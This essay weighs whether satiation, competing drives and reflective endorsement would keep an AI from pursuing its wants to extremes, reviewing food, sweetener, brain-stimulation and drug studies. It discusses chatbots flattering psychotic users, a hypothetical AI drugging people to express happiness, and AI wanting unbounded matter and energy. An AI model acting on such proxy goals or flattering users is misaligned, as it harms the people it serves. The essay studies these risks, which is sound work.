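# Satiation, competing drives and reflective endorsement as limits on the pursuit of superstimuli

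## The superstimulus argument and the objection from human moderation

A superstimulus, also called a supernormal stimulus, triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The idea comes from the study of animal behavior, where the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen did much of the early work. He offered a nesting oystercatcher a choice between its own egg and a dummy egg far bigger than any oystercatcher could lay, and the bird tried to brood the dummy. A preference for bigger eggs had presumably served oystercatchers well, and selection had never limited it because no nest had ever held an egg that size.

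People make superstimuli for themselves. In Gulf Today's *How to calm down an overstimulated brain* (2026), the writer Nicklas Brendborg compares the strawberry with strawberry-flavored candy, whose makers worked out that people like the fruit largely because it is sweet. Sweetness used to be a good sign that fruit was ripe and safe. On this account, humans never evolved a limit on their desire for sweet food, because natural food is only so sweet. Most people with unlimited candy don't eat unlimited amounts of it, although the account, taken at face value, predicts that they would. A dispute about artificial intelligence now depends partly on why they don't.

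In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI, if built with anything like current methods, will wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their argument relies partly on a prediction that such an AI would want strange substitutes for what its makers trained it toward, much as humans came to want ice cream and artificial sweetener. The objection is that humans want those things in moderation.

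### From squirrels to sucralose

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay by Yudkowsky and Soares on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, begins with squirrels. Squirrels hoard nuts because they want to hoard, not because they plan to survive until spring and mate. Such a plan would require a brain able to represent winter, eating, mating and the links among them, and squirrels' ancestors had to get through many winters before any brain like that existed. A bare compulsion to bury nuts was far easier for mutation to produce, and it worked. Squirrels still hoard inefficiently, and the essay cites studies in which they failed to recover upwards of 70 percent of what they hid.

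In this story, reproduction is the training target, which is what the shaping process selected for. The urge to hoard is a proxy preference, a want that tracked the target in the old environment but may not in a new one. The human sweet tooth has a similar history. Genes could easily connect taste buds to an existing reward system, but connecting that reward to the concept of nutrition would have been much harder because no ancestor had the concept. Sweet food was usually nourishing and nourished people had more children, so the crude connection was good enough.

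An observer has almost no way to tell the proxy from the target while the environment stays the same, a point Soares stresses in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Early humans might have cared about reproduction as such, or about various things that happened to lead to it. Both theories predict that early humans would breed successfully and that cleverer ones would breed more successfully still, so their breeding doesn't favor either theory. Watching them eat honeycomb might suggest that they valued sweetness, but the theories only make clearly different predictions once people can create new options for themselves. Soares argues that if people cared about reproduction, they would compete for places in sperm and egg banks the way they compete over higher education, whereas they actually invented birth control, Oreos and Doritos.

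The third step of the argument concerns what a mind ends up wanting. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) picks out three human tastes that Yudkowsky and Soares think an observer would have found very hard to foresee: ice cream, sucralose, and sex with contraception. As he paraphrases them, knowing how selection or training produced a mind is little help in predicting what it will want outside those conditions. Sucralose is the neatest example because it delivers a sweet taste with none of the energy, though its effect on hunger is a separate question. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without the reproduction that selection favored.

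Applying the argument to AI depends on how companies make these systems. To make a chatbot, engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the output's score on some measure. The training target is a good score, meaning high reward or low loss. Yudkowsky and Soares think this puts engineers in the position of natural selection. Engineers can strengthen behavior that scores well, but they do not choose the internal machinery that produces it.

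Yudkowsky and Soares's favorite present-day illustration is flattery. If users approve of answers that help them, a record of their approval fits "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped" equally well, and gradient descent may settle on whichever is easier to learn. Some chatbots have flattered users who were developing psychosis. Soares points out that the same models, asked in the abstract, would say that a person with those symptoms should be told to get some sleep. He and Yudkowsky read this as a shallow drive, like the squirrel's, operating in conditions that training did not cover. A more powerful system would have more options. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example of an AI that drugs people so that they express happiness. It then gives a harder case, in which whatever best satisfies the AI's internal preference is as far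 from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

The flattery cases are decent evidence that training can instill a proxy, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with it. For that, the argument relies on the comparison with evolution, which has an obvious weakness. Kraus (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer could pause human evolution, try out clever test cases and make changes. AI companies can do all of this. How much it helps depends on whether the tests reach the conditions in which the proxy and the target diverge, and Soares's two theories of early humans suggest that they may not.

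### Why ice cream is the example

Yudkowsky used to present ice cream as a superstimulus, saying that nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, salt and fat. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that early humans had honey and gazelle fat. Honey is 82 percent sugar, so an even mixture of honey and animal fat is about 41 percent sugar and 50 percent fat, while ice cream is roughly 20 percent sugar and 10 percent fat. With a bit more fat, the mixture also has more salt than ice cream.

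Yudkowsky conceded the point and rebuilt the example around it. If sugar, salt and fat alone determined what people like, they ought to prefer honey-drenched fat. Instead they prefer ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment and lacks the micronutrients that used to come with rich food. Its appeal also depends on its being frozen, which has no obvious connection to anything ancestral humans needed. So hardly anybody could have named in advance the food that comes near to maxing out human taste buds. For the old version of the argument, which was about sheer intensity, Yudkowsky suggested the example of a man scrolling through pornography on Tumblr. Two-dimensional images are new, and an endless supply of them overdrives the Coolidge effect, the renewed sexual interest that male animals show in a new partner.

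Pornography is therefore a superstimulus in Tinbergen's sense, like his dummy eggs, while ice cream mainly illustrates how hard it is to predict where a preference will lead. In the book, aliens who have studied human evolution predict that humans will like bear fat with honey and salt flakes. A blogger tested this by serving rendered bear fat that way to other writers, and the six who filled in a survey gave both the bear fat and ice cream an average of 8.5 out of ten. The tasters had volunteered to eat bear fat, so the scores are weak evidence. Yudkowsky replied that supermarkets do not sell it, but the aliens' prediction may still have been less wrong than the book suggests.

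The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's essay, goes further and says that all three human tastes were predictable. Any creature with limited computing power needs detectors for useful subgoals, such as having found ripe fruit. Those detectors will check only a few features, with limited precision, and selection will tune them to the distinctions that mattered in the old environment. Something new that matches on the checked features will set them off. If that is right, engineers might forecast many of the analogous failures in AI. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that the scheme fits sucralose but not poetry, chess or monasticism, which are related in a far more complicated way to anything selection favored. Grunewald seems to have the stronger argument. Lieder's account explains why detectors misfire in general, and it would have helped somewhat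 in predicting sweeteners, but it is hard to see how anyone could have used it to predict monasticism.

### The objection in four premises

None of this settles how much ice cream people eat. Here is the objection from human moderation, set out as an argument:

1. Most people with cheap access to superstimuli do not pursue them to the limit.
2. The reason is satiation, competing drives and reflective endorsement.
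3. Trained AI systems will have analogous structure.
4. That structure would keep their conduct within bounds that people can live with.

Satiation is the drop in a thing's value to a person as they get more of it, because an internal need has been filled. Competing drives are wants that draw on the same time, money or attention, so pursuing one leaves less for the others. Reflective endorsement is approving of one's own desire after thinking about it, and wanting to act on it. A smoker who wishes the craving would go away does not reflectively endorse it.

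Premise 1 includes the words "cheap access" because a person who would drink all day but cannot afford to is not an example of moderation. Premise 2 matters because people also hold back for reasons unrelated to how their wants are structured, such as the law or their neighbors' opinions, and an AI powerful enough to worry about might be constrained by neither. Premise 3 could be true while premise 4 is false, since an AI might have several competing drives and still, on balance, want a very great deal.

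The fullest statement of the objection is in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by an anonymous reader with a background in academic social science and national security. The reviewer accepts that training will give AI systems odd wants that nobody can predict, but does not see why those wants should be boundless. The reviewer argues that humans did not acquire a "boundless desire to eat sucralose." Nobody starves or stays childless from eating too much of it, and nobody is grinding up dolphins to feed the supply chain. A millionaire would happily accept another $20 but will not walk the streets at night offering sex for it, because doing so would interfere with nearly everything else the millionaire wants. The reviewer would also gladly be rid of the mosquitoes in the back yard and knows which pesticides would work, but does not spray because the pesticides would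 kill the butterflies and fireflies too.

Satiation does very little in these cases, as the reviewer acknowledges. According to the review, people stop because their drives conflict and because actions have side effects, and sometimes the conflict ends in deadlock and they keep to the status quo. The reviewer leaves open whether AI systems would show declining returns (each further unit of a thing being worth less than the last) or any attachment to the status quo, and suggests that perhaps nobody knows yet. The reviewer is honest about this uncertainty, but argues well only for the first two premises and mostly hopes that the third is true.

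A shorter version came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a critic of the book asked why AI systems should develop bizarre preferences when almost all organisms have normal ones. Humans, for example, like ice cream and do not like jet fuel. Another reader replied that this was backwards, since people call ice cream normal because humans like it. The critic accepted this, but argued that a taste for ice cream would seem only slightly abnormal to someone who knew that ancestral humans liked berries. A life devoted to eating as much sugar as a body can survive would be very alien, and humans do not live like that. The critic concluded that the evolutionary comparison supports weird preferences in AI but not extremely bizarre ones.

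Reflection hardly figures in either version. It appears in the replies to the bear fat tasting, where one commenter recommended eating far too much sugar once and paying attention to how it feels. After that, the commenter said, the desire itself changes, and ice cream is no longer a temptation to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a similar point in a note to their essay on proxies, where they say that what people know about nutrition sometimes changes what they eat, even against their cravings.

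### Divergence and extremity

By calling ice cream "slightly abnormal" in the restatement, the Forum critic concedes that human wants diverged from what selection favored and denies only that they became excessive. Much of the argument over the book conflates two claims here. Divergence is the claim that an AI's wants will differ from its training target. Extremity is the claim that it will pursue its wants, whatever they are, without limit.

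Neither claim implies the other. A couple who use contraception, have one child and eat ice cream on Saturdays have diverged a long way from the training target, but their behavior isn't extreme. A man who spent every waking hour donating to sperm banks would be behaving in an extreme way without diverging from that target at all.

The objection from human moderation directly addresses only how extreme the pursuit of superstimuli is. If everyone ate ice cream in sensible portions, they would still be eating it for reasons other than passing on their genes. Reflection does not bring people back to pursuing genetic fitness either. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, also on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people judge their preferences by their other preferences. Someone who gives up sugar after thinking it over does it for health, or to live to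 see the grandchildren, and most people who think hard about reproduction would still rather love a few children than spend their lives in donor clinics. People do restrain themselves, but they do so by human standards that evolution did not select for as such.

The semi-outsider reviewer makes a separate objection that does bear on divergence. Selection favored reproduction, and calories were only a means to it. In a rich country with too much food, sugar makes people obese and obesity harms fertility, so a sweetener without calories may correct for this and bring people closer to what selection favored. This seems right about sucralose, and it makes the book's favorite example an awkward one. But the objection doesn't apply to contraception, so the case for divergence doesn't depend on sucralose.

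Keeping the two claims apart also helps with Hanson's objection that the book's reasoning proves too much. He argues that if nobody can predict what changed minds will want, and powerful minds with unpredictable wants would kill everyone else, then people should fear their distant descendants as much as any machine, since culture will change those descendants too. Hanson's paraphrase goes straight from divergence to catastrophe. That step needs a further premise, and a large part of it is that the divergent wants are extreme.

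Yudkowsky and Soares also argue directly that an AI would pursue its preferences to extremes, and this argument depends little on the ice cream example. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they grant that some preferences can be satisfied. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but the same person on land does not stockpile oxygen canisters. They argue that if even one preference can never be fully satisfied, such as a wish to make the world better, then the whole set can't be either. An AI with many messy preferences would need only one of this kind to have a use for any additional matter and energy. The reviewer's millionaire directly challenges this argument, because the millionaire has open-ended wants and still does not behave like a maximizer. The two sides disagree about whether open-ended wants lead to open-ended behavior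 when they are held alongside other wants that conflict with them.

The human half of the objection, premises 1 and 2, can be tested fairly directly. Satiation is best studied through sweetness, because sweeteners separate the taste from the calories that normally fill a person up. Drugs put competing drives under the most strain. Pornography and the new appetite-suppressing medicines show what reflective endorsement can do, and the medicines also show what happens to a craving when a drug reduces it. Premise 3 depends on whether training gives AI systems anything like satiation or competing drives, and on whether an AI that reflected on its wants would find a reason in them to hold back. Premise 4 depends on whether many limited drives make a limited agent, which human evidence can only partly answer. Even if premise 3 holds, premise 4 could fail, because an AI with divergent wants and moderate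 habits might still leave people very little room.

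## Satiation, tested on sweetness

People who have just finished a large lunch will usually turn down a second one, even if it is free. This counts as satiation only because the first lunch met a need. The cause matters because several other processes also make people lose interest, and those processes would restrain someone surrounded by superstimuli quite differently.

### Satiation and its neighbors

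Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. People who move next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains, even though the noise never met a need. An unfamiliar sound still gets their attention.

Tolerance to a drug means that the same dose has less effect because the body has adjusted to it. The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an experiment in which animals received ethanol every day after a warning cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to compensate for the drug in advance, which is different from being satiated. Tolerance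 also tends to increase consumption, since a drinker who gets less effect from each glass may well drink more.

Someone who was once violently ill after eating oysters may refuse them for years, however hungry they are. This learned aversion depends on a memory, whereas satiation from lunch has usually worn off by dinner.

The most important distinction for the argument about AI is between satiation and diminishing marginal utility, the economists' term for the declining returns that the semi-outsider reviewer thought AI systems might show. Satiation produces declining returns, but so can preferences unrelated to a bodily need, and the returns need not ever reach zero. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its logarithm. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 is then worth as much to them as going from $1 million to $2 million. Each extra dollar is worth less than the last, but more money always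 brings some gain, which makes the preference insatiable. An AI whose returns declined in this way would become less eager for resources as it acquired them, but it would always want more.

### A reward that runs out

Keramati and Gutkin wanted to connect reinforcement learning with the theory of how organisms keep temperature, blood sugar and similar quantities near a fixed level. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent learns from reward, a number that strengthens or weakens behavior. Theorists usually stipulate the reward, but Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the body's needs.

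Let H be an internal state, such as the level of sugar in the blood, and let H* be its set point, the level that is best for the organism. The drive, D, is the distance between them. For an organism with several needs, they define it as

D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where the sum runs over the needs, and the constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as a need gets worse. If something the organism eats or does adds K to its internal state, the reward is the amount of drive that this removes:

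r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In a simple example with one need, the set point is 10 and the drive is D = (10 − H)². A hungry animal starts at H = 4, so its drive is 36. It then eats three equal portions, each adding 3 units. The first portion raises H to 7 and lowers the drive to 9, for a reward of 27. The second raises H to 10 and lowers the drive to zero, for a reward of 9. The third raises H to 13 and the drive back to 9, for a reward of minus 9. The rewards differ only because the animal's state changed. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a later restatement of the theory, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also stress that the same food rewards a hungry organism and punishes an overfed one.

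The rewards in this model always add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the animal in the example can't collect more than 36 in total, no matter how much food is around. When it burns energy and gets hungry again, it loses reward that the next meal gives back. Keramati and Gutkin prove a more general result for agents that discount the future, meaning that they give less weight to later rewards. For such an agent, the behavior that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point.

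This result is useful to defenders of human moderation. Whether a maximizer takes as much as it can depends on what it maximizes. An agent with homeostatic reward, defined as the reduction of an internal need, can maximize perfectly and still leave food uneaten.

### Where taste and nourishment come apart

The proof needs the organism to measure its own needs correctly, and organisms have trouble doing this in time. Digestion takes a while, and an animal that waited for it to finish before deciding whether a berry was worth eating would learn very slowly. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate how much a mouthful will help. Call the estimate E. The reward is then

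r = D(H) − D(H + E)

while the body's actual state still changes by K, whatever the food really contained.

An older experiment, which Keramati and Gutkin reproduce in simulation, separates the two quantities. Thirsty birds had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected it and introduced a yellow one. For some birds, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they soon switched to it, then pecked less as their thirst faded. For others, it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube, and they never took it up. Water therefore reinforced pecking only when it reached the mouth, but the total amount received by either route determined when a bird stopped seeking more.

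A manufacturer can exploit this arrangement by selling food that tastes good but doesn't nourish. Suppose the hungry animal at H = 4 finds a food that tastes as if it were worth 3 units but provides no energy. The first portion gives a reward of 27, as before. H stays at 4, so every later portion also gives 27. If anything, the animal's need grows as it burns energy, and each portion then gives slightly more reward than the last. Keramati and Gutkin explain saccharin's appeal to animals as this kind of overestimate of what the food will do for them.

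They treat rich food differently. For what they call hyperpalatable food, which is loaded with fat, sugar or salt, they add a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need at all. The calories are real, so H rises normally, but every portion pays T extra. With a bonus of 12, the rewards for successive portions compare as follows:

| Portion | Ordinary food | Rich food, with a bonus of 12 | Taste without nourishment |
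|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 39 | 27 |
| Second | 9 | 21 | 27 |
| Third | −9 | 3 | 27 |
| Fourth | −27 | −15 | 27 |

An animal that eats for as long as eating is rewarding will stop after two portions of ordinary food. With rich food it stops after three, with H at 13 instead of 10. With the empty food it doesn't stop. In Keramati and Gutkin's own simulations of rich food, the agents also overshot the set point and then settled at a higher level. A superstimulus therefore delays satiation if it has real calories and can prevent it if it doesn't.

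Even the desire for air, which Yudkowsky and Soares grant can be satisfied, has the same weakness. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and much less on low oxygen. A person who walks into a room full of pure nitrogen keeps exhaling carbon dioxide, so they feel no great distress before passing out.

### Sucralose

The model leaves room for several reasons why people stop drinking diet soda, although the last column of the table, taken literally, implies that they would continue indefinitely. People who drink diet soda also eat lunch, which meets the need. They may also learn from experience that the sweetener doesn't meet it. Keramati and Gutkin allow that an animal can correct its estimate this way, and if E falls to zero for a sweetener, so does the reward. A liter of liquid also fills the stomach whatever it contains, although the simple version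 of the model ignores this.

Researchers can test the narrower claim that sweetness without energy fails to satisfy. Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) did so in *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, a study of 75 young adults, some of a healthy weight and others with overweight or obesity. Each participant had three drinks on separate days and in random order: water, a drink sweetened with sucralose, and a drink sweetened with 75 grams of ordinary sugar, about as much as in two cans of cola. The researchers asked participants how hungry they were and used brain scans to measure blood flow in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control appetite.

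Participants were hungrier and had more blood flow in the hypothalamus after sucralose than after sugar. Sugar, unlike sucralose, raised their blood glucose, and this rise was associated with lower blood flow in part of the hypothalamus. This is roughly what one would expect from the model, since sucralose provides the sweet taste without the nourishment and so leaves the need unmet.

Sucralose also raised blood flow in the hypothalamus compared with water, but people were no hungrier after it. So the trial shows that sucralose does not satisfy hunger the way sugar does, but it doesn't support the popular idea that sweeteners make people hungrier than they would otherwise have been. The trial tested only single drinks, so it can't show how years of drinking diet soda affect appetite.

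Even the contrast with sugar may depend on the amount of sugar. *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners* describes a similar crossover study in healthy young adults that used 25 grams of sugar instead of 75, and stevia and allulose instead of sucralose. Blood flow in the hypothalamus did not differ significantly between the drinks, and appetite changed by similar amounts after all of them. Perhaps 25 grams of sugar is too little for the body to register as a meal, but the sweeteners also differed between the two studies, so it's hard to be sure.

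### Tired of one food, ready for another

People can also be full of one food and still want another. Researchers call this sensory-specific satiety. As a person eats a food, it becomes less pleasant relative to foods they haven't eaten. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Edmund Rolls discovered this while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. The neuron responded to a sweet taste until the monkey had eaten its fill. When Rolls then offered the monkey a peanut from his pocket, the neuron responded massively.

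Barbara Rolls and colleagues (1981) then tested people. In *Sensory specific satiety in man*, volunteers rated several foods, ate one of them for lunch and rated them all again. Their liking fell more for the food they had eaten than for the others. In *Variety in a meal enhances food intake in man*, from the same year, people ate about a third more when their sandwiches came with four fillings than when they came with one. *Sensory specific satiety* cites a later comparison in which people ate 60 percent more in a four-course meal than in a single course.

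This effect may not be satiation in the sense used here. It looks more like habituation, since a diner who can't finish the potatoes but has room for cake hasn't met a need for potatoes while still needing cake. Rolls and colleagues found the same effect with chocolates that differed only in color, so nutrition can't explain it. It also appears in people with amnesia, so it doesn't depend on remembering what one has just eaten.

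Whatever its mechanism, sensory-specific satiety restrains people. It probably worked well when people ate whatever was available, because it moved them from the food they had plenty of to foods with other nutrients. In a supermarket, where there are many other foods to switch to, it gives people a reason to keep eating. *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* suggests that combining contrasting flavors in one product may have a similar effect to a change of course, renewing the pleasure before it fades. This is plausible, but the evidence is much better for variety across dishes than for variety within a single product.

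### Ultra-processed diets

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) reports the best test of how far modern food overrides satiation. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fiber, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked.

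Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. Yet they didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, and their ratings of hunger and fullness were about the same on both diets. This is strange if satiation measures energy, because they felt similarly full after eating very different amounts of it.

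Their intake was still limited. The researchers offered each person about 5,400 calories a day, including snacks, and people on the ultra-processed diet ate around 3,000. Their intake also drifted down over the two weeks, although the gap between the diets was still 459 calories a day in the final week. On the one day a week that participants spent in a sealed chamber, with a separate menu, they ate about the same amount on either diet. The particular dishes therefore seem to matter a good deal, and their effect may not come from being ultra-processed.

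One possible cause is energy density, or calories per gram of food. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed meals were about 85 percent more energy-dense than the unprocessed ones. Hall's follow-up trial tests this directly. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results for 18 of a planned 36 participants, who each spent a week on each of four diets. One diet was minimally processed and three were ultra-processed. Of those three, one was energy-dense and high in hyperpalatable foods, one was energy-dense with fewer hyperpalatable foods, and one was low in both.

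Hall told Nutrition Action's Bonnie Liebman that people ate about 1,000 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet high in both energy density and hyperpalatable foods than on the minimally processed diet, and gained about two pounds in a week. They did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both, even though it contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. When the food was dense but fewer items were hyperpalatable, they overate, though perhaps by less. Ratings of appetite and pleasantness again did not differ significantly. The exact numbers may change, because Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the team was still analyzing the full data (*This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day*).

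These results may mean that people decide when to stop eating partly by the bulk of their food, which used to be a fair guide to its energy. Early humans had honey and animal fat, but they could seldom have made whole meals of either. Bulk is a poor guide to the energy in dense food. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a secondary analysis of the 2019 meals, argues that people show some sensitivity to calories when meals are rich in energy. If so, people register energy as well as bulk, but not accurately enough to prevent the overeating that Hall found.

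People can also overeat because they eat too fast for satiation to stop them. Hall suggested to The Philadelphia Inquirer that by the time the gut had signaled fullness, fast eaters might already have eaten too much. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch trial in which 41 adults ate two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each. The researchers matched the diets for energy density and for how much people liked the food, but one had textures that took longer to chew. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the chewier diet. The softer diet got more of its energy from fat, but the researchers found that this didn't account for the gap. Nestle (2024), who writes about food policy, reports on another crossover trial in which people ate 813 more calories on ultra-processed food than on other food, and its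 investigators also attributed this to less chewing. In the interim results of Hall's follow-up, by contrast, people ate at about the same speed on all the diets, but their intake still differed by 1,000 calories. Energy density and texture probably both matter, and either can be enough to make people eat more.

Ultra-processed food does not always override satiation. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* describes a trial in England in which 55 adults with overweight or obesity spent eight weeks on each kind of diet. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost about 2 percent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. Product designers can make food that satiates if they have a reason to.

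### What the population figures add

Trials last weeks, but the objection from human moderation is about how people live, and the official figures on that are mixed. The US dietary guidelines published in 2020 put average intake of added sugar at nearly 270 calories a day, or more than 13 percent of all calories, against a recommended limit of 10 percent. That is too much sugar, but far less than a person devoted to sweetness could eat. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 40.3 percent of American adults had obesity between August 2021 and August 2023, compared with about 13 percent in the early 1960s. The World Health Organization estimates that 16 percent of adults worldwide had obesity in 2022.

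Hall pointed out to Liebman that genes explain much of the variation in weight between people in the same environment, but haven't changed enough in half a century to explain the rise in weight. The food has changed in that time, and American farms now grow about 15,000 calories of corn, soy, wheat and rice per person per day, most of which goes to exports, animal feed, fuel and the cheap ingredients of processed food.

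These figures are easily consistent with premise 1 of the objection, that most people with cheap access to superstimuli do not pursue them to the limit. Even people with severe obesity stop eating at some point in every meal. But if "within bounds" means within the bounds that are good for people, or that they would choose, then satiation fails for roughly two in five US adults. The pattern looks like the middle column of the table. People overshoot, then tend to settle at a higher level.

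Their bodies may then resist losing the added weight. Hall studied contestants on *The Biggest Loser*, a television show with a $250,000 prize for losing the largest share of one's weight. They lost 130 pounds on average in 30 weeks, but six years later they had regained about two-thirds of it. People burn fewer calories and get hungrier as they lose weight, which is part of the reason so many now take drugs that reduce appetite. In a sense, satiation was still limiting how much the contestants ate, but it allowed them to move back toward a weight they had worked hard to leave and presumably did not want to return to.

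The human evidence supports the defenders of moderation in that satiation does restrain people, but satiation evolved as a proxy, just as the sweet tooth did. Natural selection could not give people a direct sense of having eaten the right amount for a long and fertile life. It gave them cruder signals, such as a full stomach, rising blood sugar and boredom with a taste, which tracked the right amount well enough in the environment where they evolved. Food companies have found products that get past these signals, apparently without always knowing which feature was responsible. The same caution would apply to the homeostatic rewards that some researchers now give to artificial agents, since those agents also have to estimate their needs.

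### Electrodes in the brain

Food passes through the stomach, which may trigger a signal to stop eating. Electrical stimulation of the brain bypasses the stomach and can produce reward without food or bodily need. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (1954), James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats and let them press a lever for a brief pulse of current. With the electrode in certain places, the rats pressed repeatedly, but they soon stopped when the experimenters switched off the current. Olds later found that some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for a day or more, until they were exhausted.

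In the model, the current supplies the reward without changing H, so it is the purest case of the table's last column. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation on bar pressing for food under conditions of deprivation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for current. This session was their only chance to eat. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent it pressing for current and neglected the food to the point of starvation.

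The conditions were artificial. A rat in a bare box with one hour a day to eat is under much more pressure than a person with a kitchen, and electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus does not occur in nature. Satiation can also weaken the effect. Hoebel and Teitelbaum (1962), in *Hypothalamic Control of Feeding and Self-Stimulation*, found that rats pressed less for current at some sites after a large meal. Stimulation at those sites apparently acted on the same system as hunger, so food could reduce the pressing even though the current itself could not.

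*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a similar human case, a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. At worst, she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. One patient with chronic pain is weak evidence about people in general, but the case suggests that lack of access to such a device is part of what protects most people from this sort of behavior.

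Routtenberg and Lindy's rats are a harder case for the objection than a failure of satiation alone would be, because a competing drive also failed to stop them. They grew hungrier every day and could have pressed the other lever for food, but they kept choosing brain stimulation.

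## Competing drives, tested on drugs

A competing drive usually limits a pursuit better than hunger did in Routtenberg and Lindy's rats. A father who would enjoy a third beer may stop at two because he has to drive his daughter to swimming practice, and he wants to do that more than he wants the beer. He isn't sated, since he would gladly drink it if somebody else were driving. Reflective endorsement needn't be involved either, because he can stop without having any opinion about whether his taste for beer is good.

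Because this kind of restraint requires no reflection, researchers can study it in animals. Drugs are a good test because they act directly on the brain's reward system, often more strongly than anything an animal would meet in nature.

### Dividing a limited budget

In 1854 the German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen worked out how a person should divide a limited budget among several goods. The rule, now called Gossen's second law, is to keep spending until the last unit of each good yields the same value per unit of cost. For two goods, x and y, with prices p, this means

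(value of the last unit of x) / pₓ = (value of the last unit of y) / pᵧ

If the two sides differ, the person can do better by shifting some money, time, effort or risk from the lower side to the higher one.

Suppose a man has 12 free hours a week to divide between a drug and his friends. The first dose of the week is worth 12 to him, the second 11, the third 10 and so on. The first hour with his friends is worth 10, the second 9, the third 8 and so on. Each dose takes two hours, including the time he spends earning the money for it and recovering. The table shows how he would divide his time under the rule, and what changes if the drug gets cheaper or his friends move away.

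| Situation | Doses | Hours on the drug | Hours with friends | Value per hour of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dose costs two hours | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 for both |
| A dose costs one hour | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 for both |
| A dose costs two hours, no friends | 6 | 12 | 0 | 3.5 for the drug |

Halving the price of a drug more than doubles the number of doses a user takes. Losing his friends also doubles the number, although neither the drug nor his liking for it has changed.

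In this example the man gradually tires of the drug. Suppose instead that every dose were worth 12 to him, however many he had taken. If each dose required two hours, the drug would yield 6 an hour, and he would still spend his first four hours with his friends because each of those is worth at least 7. So competing wants can limit a want that never satiates. But if a dose required only one hour, the drug would yield 12 an hour, more than even the first hour with his friends, and he would spend all his time on it. Without satiation, a modest drop in the time a drug requires can turn moderate use into use that takes up all of someone's time.

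The rule also predicts abstinence if even the first dose yields less per hour than everything else a person could do with the time. This is presumably most people's situation with heroin.

Animals respond in roughly this way to the amount of a reward and the work needed to get it. Woolverton, a drug researcher, analyzed an experiment in which three rhesus monkeys chose between injections of cocaine and pellets of food. The monkeys took more cocaine as the dose went up. In similar experiments, monkeys took less cocaine when the alternative was more food.

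### Cocaine against sweet water

In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers. One delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, so that they knew what it did, and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart. They were neither hungry nor thirsty. On the first day they had no preference, but by the second they favored saccharin, and in the end 94 percent preferred it.

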